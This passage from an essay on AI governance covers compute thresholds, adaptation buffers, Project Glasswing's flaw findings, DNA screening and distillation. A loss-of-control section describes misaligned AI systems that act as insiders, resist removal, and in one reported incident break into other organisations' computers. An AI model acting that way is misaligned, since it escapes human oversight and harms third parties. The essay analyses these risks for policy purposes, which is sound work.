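MIRI proposes such a halt. Its inspectors would mainly need to know whether chips were training a new model or running an old one, and they might not have to read users' messages to find out. But the agreement would also involve monitoring researchers. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so interviews and intelligence work would affect a small group very heavily.

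Alexander thinks critics exaggerate the burden of regulating chips. In Astral Codex Ten, he compares Plan A's rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. These controls annoy doctors and patients but have not created a police state. The comparison works well for chip factories and large data centres, but it does not support MIRI's ban on research, because Plan A would require companies to publish their research.

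Critics' other major worry is that whoever runs the controls will gain too much power. A government could use its control over chips to entrench itself permanently, they fear, especially while democracy is weakening in many countries. MIRI answers that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply is fair if superintelligence is coming soon and someone can control it. If it is far away, the agreement could create powerful institutions long before anyone needed them.

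The danger also depends on the choice of institution. In MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would initially make up the whole executive council, and each could veto its decisions. Neither could change the rules alone, but other countries would have no vote. The treaty in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement instead gives the council 15 members, ten of them elected, and lets a majority make most decisions. This spreads power more widely but makes it easier for the council to overrule one of the countries whose participation matters most.

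High costs can also make an agreement less safe by making governments more likely to abandon it. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates a 10% chance that, under the plan, a secret project would reach a very advanced level of AI undetected before 2040, and a 50% chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken by then. If those estimates are roughly right, a somewhat looser limit that governments kept to could protect people better than a stricter one they soon abandoned.

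### Harms that do not follow the weakest-link rule

MIRI distinguishes extinction from disasters that humanity could probably survive, many of which do not justify such strict limits. Job losses accumulate much as AI-written fraud does, because they depend on how many employers adopt AI and how quickly. A lone developer with 16 chips would make almost no difference to total job losses or fraud.

Accidents that mainly affect a developer's own clients do not follow the weakest-link rule either. The danger that someone will use AI to seize power depends more on the strongest developers and governments than on the weakest, because seizing power requires being able to overpower everyone else. Strict limits on small clusters therefore do little to prevent such a takeover.

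An engineered pandemic is partly a weakest-link harm, since one release could spread across the world. But vaccines, protective equipment and early detection could limit the deaths, and people can prepare all three before an attack. The better those defences are, the fewer AI developers a norm against such weapons must cover.

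## The view that defenders need only stay ahead

Some people accept that dangerous AI capabilities will eventually spread, and want a safety norm mainly to delay this. If the leading developers hold a capability back for long enough, software makers can repair their programs and health services can stock up on masks. Outsiders who later get the capability can then do much less harm with it.

Such a norm can leave out most of the world's compute, and it has to hold for months or years instead of decades. But it relies heavily on people outside the AI industry, such as hospital managers and the volunteers who maintain free software.

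### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Reaching the frontier costs more every year, so few developers can do it, while a fixed capability gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it.

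Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects a permanent ban on a fixed AI capability to become more intrusive and less effective in the same way.

She would rather make use of the gap between the leading models and the ones anyone can get, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During this time defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Their preparations succeed if:

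**time until outsiders have the capability > time defenders need to prepare**

Both times run from the moment defenders can see the capability coming. Toner wants to lengthen the time defenders have by delaying the release of open-weight models and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Suppose tests warn of a capability four months before the first model has it, and an open-weight model with the same capability follows seven months after that first model. Defenders then have 11 months to prepare. If they need 14, they have to close the three-month gap with earlier forecasts, a longer delay or faster preparation.

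Coverage matters because the first careless release ends the time defenders have to prepare. Suppose four developers reach a dangerous capability two months apart, and the fourth publishes its weights immediately. Defenders then have six months from the first developer's success, however careful the first three are. The norm therefore has to cover every developer near the frontier, but only until the defences are ready.

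### Using the time

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what defenders can do with a buffer. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing how far the capability spreads. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can intervene at three points:

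- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder to attempt, for example by keeping staff contact details private.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff and limiting who can open the files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards, for example by storing false documents among the real ones so that a thief cannot rely on them.

None of these measures depends on which model wrote the emails, so they work equally well when the model's developer doesn't follow the norm. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses worked.

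The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on resilience and less on delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that restricting access to powerful models is brittle. If a society's main protection is that only a few companies have a capability, a single leak or a cheaper training method can remove that protection. Concentration also creates shared weaknesses, as when worms spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

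Kapoor and Narayanan develop the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. For years, freely available programs have searched software for flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more, partly because they had better access to their own systems. On the early internet, though, teenagers brought down major websites before security caught up, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk in the same way. They want governments to pay for security testing there and to reward people who report flaws.

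Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because a buffer is useless if nobody prepares during it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants inventors to concentrate on technologies that favour defence. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He worries about central authorities as well as attackers, so he prefers tools that protect people no matter who is in charge. Under one of his proposals, if an AI hacked computers and used them to cause a catastrophe, their owners would be partly liable, which would give owners a reason to secure their machines before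 an attack.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends after two months. Buildings already filter their air, and about 60% of people wear masks when a pocket device detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. A simple model shows why incomplete coverage can be enough. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, and a share c of people follow a measure that cuts transmission by a fraction e, the outbreak shrinks when:

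**R × (1 − c × e) < 1**

If R is 2 and a measure is 90% effective, about 56% of people have to follow it to keep an outbreak from growing. If the air were unfiltered and R were 3, about 74% would have to. A defence against disease can therefore protect a large minority of people it doesn't reach, whereas one person may be enough to defeat a norm against building a pathogen.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

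AI gives better tools to both attackers and defenders, so it matters which side gains more. The offence-defence balance is how easily attackers can do harm compared with how easily defenders can prevent it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, used simple models of conflict to study how this balance changes as both sides invest more. They found that growing investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

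Their main digital example is the search for zero days, software flaws that attackers know about and defenders do not. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random. The expected number S that only the attacker has found is:

**S = A × (N − D) / N**

For a system with 100 flaws and two equally capable sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
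|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When neither side has searched much, the two rarely find the same flaws, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more ways in. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker mostly finds ones the defender already knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in a long border until it is large enough to hold the whole line.

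A head start can help defenders avoid the dangerous cases in the middle of the table. If both sides can find 30 flaws, attackers can use 21. If defenders have a better model for a while and find 90 flaws before attackers find 30, attackers can use only three.

The formula assumes that the number of flaws is fixed, although programmers and AI systems add new ones every day. It also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that overlap between the two searches favours the defender, and the searches may overlap more when both sides use similar AI tools.

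The most doubtful assumption today is that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If it repairs only a fraction f, the attacker can use A × (N − fD) / N flaws. When both sides find 90 flaws out of 100, the attacker can use 9 if the defender repairs all the flaws it finds, about 50 if it repairs half, and 82 if it repairs a tenth. When repairs are incomplete, better tools for finding flaws help attackers much more than the table suggests.

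### Early access in cyber security

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of giving defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public because nobody had strong enough safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

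The number of flaws found kept rising. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from the project between April and July. By October, it had verified another 5,500 through its own scans of open-source software, which anyone can use for free and volunteers often maintain.

Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, the ledger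 had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

The ledger seems to cover only Anthropic's open-source scans, although Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presents the 217 as the result of the whole project. Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws, and maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. Many of the 37,966 findings are unconfirmed, and some are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

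The backlog remains alarming after these corrections. At 15 fixes every eight weeks, maintainers would need more than 50 years to fix the 5,500 verified open-source flaws. If the true rate were ten times higher, they would still need more than five years. Companies can fix their own code faster. Business customers used a publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

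A patch protects people only after they install it. Security researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the details of a flaw, so that users have time to update. If a maintainer writes a patch in two weeks and users install it in the next 45 days, the whole process takes about two months, well under the six or seven months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. But Anthropic says the wait for installation is often long, though it gives no average, and some machines in hospitals and factories go years without updates. Until users update, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, as GLM 5.3 did in the Firefox test.

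The condition for protection therefore seems to hold for a well-funded browser whose users update automatically, but not for much of the open-source software that other programs depend on. Defenders already have little time, because the open-weight models of October 2026 had roughly the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had when Glasswing began.

Attackers have so far made little visible use of these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could also mean that defenders repaired the important flaws in time, or that some attacks have gone unnoticed.

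Anthropic has since tried to keep the defenders' advantage by giving different customers different levels of access. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. Ordinary users could not get past the first prompt on any of them. Safeguards blocked 46 of the tasks for customers approved for defensive work, but none for customers approved to simulate attacks, who completed 34. This gives vetted experts nearly the full capability and denies it to most attackers, but that advantage lasts only until another developer offers an equally capable model to everyone.

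### Biology

Developing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing a program. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first major Western vaccines about 11 months later. Most of the world's people waited even longer for a dose. If biological capabilities spread as quickly as cyber capabilities, a vaccine that scientists started developing only when the first dangerous model appeared would come too late.

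Other defences can be ready before an attack. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease more widely, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. These take years to build, but they do not depend on knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose.

Attackers face delays too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot cannot simply provide. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with practical skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly split 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the set, and chance could easily explain the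 difference.

The result suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It does not rule out a smaller benefit, which the trial could hardly have detected because so few people in either group finished. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who already have the practical skill that the novices lacked.

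Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

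Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. If she was right, governments have used up well over a year of it. As one defence, she, Kapoor and Narayanan all recommend checking who is buying synthetic DNA.

### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate purpose. This safeguard works whether the customer learned biology from a textbook or an AI model, so it can reduce the danger from models that no safety norm covers.

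Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose companies agree to screen orders, say they account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. A customer they refuse can try a company outside the consortium. Honest customers have no reason to switch, so the 80% figure is a much better measure of how much ordinary trade is screened than of how well screening protects against a determined attacker. Researchers testing the safeguard have found weaknesses even at companies that screen.

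The uncovered companies may also have a commercial advantage, because screening costs money and delays some orders. A legal duty on every seller to screen would remove that advantage within a country, though customers might still be able to order from abroad.

Governments have moved slowly towards a duty to screen. In 2024 the US government published a framework that would have required scientists with federal funding to buy from companies that screen, but it would not have bound privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators from both parties introduced a bill in early 2026 to make screening compulsory. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024, and the European Commission proposed mandatory rules in December 2025.

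Even 80% coverage probably prevents some attacks. An attacker has to know which companies do not screen, and each refused order creates a record that the police could follow. But if AI makes attackers more capable, it may also help them find those companies, so the uncovered fifth of the market matters more as models improve.

### Attacks without a defence and systems without an operator

Many people who want near-total coverage doubt that defenders can keep up. Some attacks may be much easier to carry out than to stop, as in the vulnerable world hypothesis, and a buffer of any length is useless if nobody can invent the defence. The forum post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* adds that while AI is improving rapidly, a small lead in intelligence could bring a very large lead in offensive power. The first system to pull ahead might then win before defenders could use their own AI to respond.

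Defenders usually prepare for an enemy who breaks in from outside, but in a loss of control, a misaligned AI system may already have legitimate access to a company's computers and the trust of its staff. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions because AI seems to make better ones. No single step looks like an attack, and people may eventually be unable to check what the systems are doing.

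Bernardi and colleagues apply the same three kinds of measure to this case. Governments could keep AI out of some high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, require human approval for particular decisions, and remove systems that do harm. These measures suit a slow loss of control, in which people notice problems while they can still act. They would not stop a system capable enough to prevent its own removal.

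Some losses of control do look like attacks. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, the agents broke into other organisations' computers much as human hackers would. Better security at those organisations would have helped, even though no criminal was involved. Hardening the world's software therefore gives some protection against misaligned systems, at least while they are not much more capable than the systems defending against them.

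Several supporters of the view accept that it has limits. Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover, and she is not optimistic about misuse if several new threats arrive within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *AI as Normal Technology* that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing those proposals cautiously and being ready to change course.

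Buterin goes furthest to address the objection. The criticism he found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon to build all the defences he wants. He would start with liability rules and, if those were not enough, would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, each signed a weekly renewal. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so nobody could keep a favoured company running while shutting down its rivals.

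Buterin's fallback needs to cover nearly as much of the world's compute as a strict treaty, though for a much shorter time. He deliberately leaves out the last 1–10%, because covering it could mean putting spy chips in consumer laptops or coercing small countries. But even 1% of the world's chips could be enough for a very large training run if a small country already had them in one data centre.

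## How much compute a dangerous system needs, and how fast that falls

Whether the last 1% of the world's chips is dangerous depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. Nobody knows how much a superintelligence would need. For existing systems, matching a capability that others have already reached takes far less compute than reaching it first, and running or adapting a finished model takes far less still.

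### Being first, catching up and using a finished model

The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its successor, Grok 4, remains the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A developer now appears able to reach the frontier with much less compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less compute. At 40% utilisation, about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.14% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

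McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov supposes 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov lowered an earlier one for the Opus models after McCandlish's announcement.

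The final training run uses only part of the compute needed to be first. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how large companies use a great deal of compute on experiments to find out which training methods work. A follower that learns the method from a paper or a former employee can skip most of the failed experiments.

Catching up with an earlier frontier model has become much easier. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022 and 2023. Lee calculated that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of that size a month. A developer also no longer needs a run of that size to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after the original GPT-4, outperformed it on most standard tests and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The compute needed therefore fell nearly threefold a year, and the true fall was larger because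 DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

Running a finished model takes about two FLOP per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter the model uses. If it uses 100 billion parameters per token, a million tokens take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a billionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Each working attack on Firefox with GLM 5.3 cost $1,000, which would rent one H100 for two or three weeks. Large models need several chips to hold their parameters, but they don't need a data centre.

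Adapting a model takes more compute than running it but far less than training one from scratch. The table's example is a 32-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on about 800,000 written examples. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so if each example was 5,000 tokens long and the model went through them twice, the total was about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, come from MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

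| Task | Example | FLOP | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a capability first | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 |
| Reach a capability first | Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 29,000 |
| Catch up | gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1,450 |
| Catch up | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| Adapt a finished model | DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model | 1.5 × 10²¹ | Less than one |
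| Run a finished model | A million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁷ | Far less than one |

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the main reason catching up takes less compute over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, says that better methods have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Its source is a 2024 study that fitted a statistical model to about a decade of published language models and attributed any improvement that compute and data did not explain to better methods. The study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, which is equivalent to 2.7 times a year.

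*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also tries a more direct method. It places many models on one scale of capability and looks for those that matched an earlier model with less compute. The savings ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable because so few pairs of models are suitable. Converting savings over short intervals into yearly rates also exaggerates them. A fivefold saving between two models released a month apart would become 240-million-fold a year.

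Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level. Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly. But prices also reflect better chips and competition between sellers, so they are a poor guide to how much compute a new training run would need.

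There are signs that progress sped up in 2026. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

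Better methods may explain only part of this. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied the research it had accumulated all at once, and used more compute. If so, much of the jump came from chips that a small developer does not have. OpenAI's data cannot show how much without figures for the compute behind each model. But McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent progress, and he expects them to improve faster as AI does more of the research.

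Threefold a year is a reasonable central figure for past progress, and anything from two to ten is possible for the next few years.

### Whether the gains reach small budgets

A secret project benefits from a new method only if the method works at the project's own scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress does not apply at small scales. Without any of the innovations it tested, matching a modern model trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP would take only about eight times as much compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the efficiency gain over a decade could be as little as twentyfold, or about 1.35 times a year, which is slower than hardware improves.

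Most of the large-scale gain came from two changes. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. This switch accounts for 72% of the gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs grow.

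This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a project just under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have a hundred million times as much compute as the paper's small experiments, and would already use a transformer and balance its data properly. The required coverage depends on whether the *next* improvements will work as well at 10²⁴ FLOP as at 10²⁶, and the paper's experiments do not reach either scale.

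Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how the choice of measurement can inflate estimates of how much new training methods reduce compute needs. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods seem to reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. But if the company used the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, matching the result with the old methods might take only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 2.5. A follower whose budget is not growing gets this smaller reduction.

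Davidson thinks the difference is probably modest when companies compare models only a few months apart. It could add up over several years. As the compute needed for a fixed capability falls from 10²⁶ towards 10²⁴ FLOP, methods that work best on large runs contribute less, so the fall may slow.

### Distillation

Followers can also learn from the leaders' finished models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers along with any visible reasoning, discards the bad answers, and trains the student to produce similar text. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also use the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, which contains more information than the text alone.

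DeepSeek measured the benefit in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper of January 2025 by improving a 32-billion-parameter model in two separate ways. Large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards its successes, brought the model to 47% on a hard mathematics competition. Training the original model instead on the 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, brought it to 73% and let it learn from R1's trial and error without repeating it.

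By the estimate above, this took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in three days. That is well below even the level at which MIRI's agreement would require a developer to report a run. Buying 4 billion tokens of the teacher's answers would cost only $40,000 at $10 per million.

Distillation does not remove the need for large training runs. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model had already taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 2,000 times as much as the distillation. DeepSeek thought that going beyond the existing frontier would still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A student model also tends to learn best what the developer thought to ask the teacher model about, and it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks than its test scores suggest.

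The compute needed to catch up can fall suddenly when a leading developer releases a model, because everyone else can then train their own models on the outputs of a better one. The leading developer can slow this by hiding the model's reasoning, closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, or keeping the model private. Once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, those precautions no longer help.

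### How far behind the followers are

The time followers take to catch up combines all these effects, so it is often more useful than an estimate of any one of them. On cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model was six or seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the open-weight gap and the Chinese gap are largely the same.

Estimates of the lag in general capability vary. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of about three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A few months later it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. MIRI's estimate for China is similar, at six months.

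The open-weight gap now seems to be growing slowly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that the best open-weight models have gained 13.3 points a year on Epoch AI's index since developers began training models to reason at length. The overall frontier has gained 16.6. If both trends continue, the lag grows each year by:

**(16.6 − 13.3) / 16.6 = 0.2 years, or about 2.4 months**

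Because the open-weight trend is uncertain, the figure could be anywhere from about one month to nearly four. At the central rate, a six-month lag would grow to about 11 months after two years. That would help defenders, but it is slow compared with the changes a single release or leak can bring.

These comparisons also use models that the public can test. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, so open-weight models are further behind the leading developers' best models than behind the models those developers sell.

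### How the tolerable share shrinks

Suppose outsiders can safely hold a share s₀ of the world's compute today, because any more would let them train a dangerous system. If the compute needed for that system falls by a factor a each year, the number of chips outsiders can safely hold falls by the same factor. If the world's stock meanwhile grows by a factor g, that smaller number is also a smaller fraction of the total. After t years the tolerable share is:

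**s = s₀ / (a × g)ᵗ**

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives average growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. If a and g are both 3, the tolerable share falls ninefold a year, so a 1% allowance becomes about 0.1% after one year and 0.01% after two.

The table starts from an allowance of 1%, or 200,000 of 20 million H100-equivalents, and shows how much of that allowance remains after two years if the world's stock of AI compute triples each year.

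| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis | Tolerable amount after two years (H100-equivalents) | Tolerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | Gains at very small scale | 110,000 | 0.06% |
| 2 times | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report* | 50,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 times | Central estimate | 22,000 | 0.01% |
| 6 times | High end of the *International AI Safety Report* | 5,600 | 0.003% |
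| 10 times | Median of direct comparisons | 2,000 | 0.001% |

Even in the slowest case, a norm that covers 99% of compute today must cover more than 99.9% in two years to give the same protection. If it still covered 99%, outsiders would hold 1.8 million H100-equivalents, about 80 times too many on the central estimate.

Negotiators can avoid the effect of g by setting an absolute limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP per training run or 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The limit stays the same however many chips the world makes.

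Better methods also weaken an absolute limit on compute. If methods improve threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will in two years achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. In less than six years, a run of that size will match Grok 4. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. Repeated cuts would eventually bring it down to the level at which the policy stops working, which Koopmanschap and Barten call the "enforcement breaking point".

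MIRI's research ban is meant to slow the algorithmic progress that reduces the compute needed for a dangerous system. Plan A relies instead on inspecting almost every cluster large enough to use the methods it would make public. The commenter backslashN calls McCandlish's announcement "really bad news" for such agreements, because unmonitored compute may be enough for a dangerous system much sooner than the agreements' designers assumed. Another commenter concludes that the pause in Plan A could not last as long as planned.

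Nesov answers that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods of 2026 cut that by a factor of three, a secret project would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. That is about 29,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days, far more than someone could keep in an ordinary office. But if the compute needed fell by a further factor of three each year, about 3,200 H100-equivalents would be enough after two years.

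### Who benefits from efficiency

Better methods help the leaders as well as the followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has.

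Suppose one developer has enough compute for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another has enough for a run of 10²⁴. If a new method makes both three times as efficient, the smaller developer gets a result that used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the larger one gets a result that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁷. The larger developer still has a 500-fold advantage. Greater efficiency therefore lets more developers reach existing capabilities, but those with the most compute still reach new ones first.

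From this, Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest developers should test for new dangers and share what they learn, and that governments should use the warning to prepare for the capability's spread. The argument supports a norm that covers the leaders closely, if the main danger comes from the newest capabilities. It is much less reassuring about the fixed capabilities that concern Toner, because the leaders' better models do not stop those from spreading and help only if they improve the defences.

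The largest training run does not always produce the best model. Transformer reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a computing capacity of roughly 77,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's. On paper, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under 40 days, so Chinese developers already have enough hardware for a run as large as those behind most of 2026's Claude models. They seem to lack the method, and the much larger amount of compute needed for experiments to find one.

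### The dispute over compute thresholds

Laws and treaties that use a compute threshold treat the size of a training run as a sign of danger. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that it is a poor sign and getting worse, because the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing. Small recent models often beat much larger old ones. Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which was less than a year older and had more than 20 times as many parameters. Developers can also improve a model after training in ways that add little to its total FLOP. Hooker prefers thresholds that are updated as the field changes and a measure of risk that combines compute with other evidence.

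Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, outsiders can check the figure, and the most capable models have generally used a great deal of compute. No test of capability has all these advantages, since a model must exist before anyone can test it. Models above the threshold would then go through proper evaluations to determine what safeguards they need. Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to update the threshold and add other measures.

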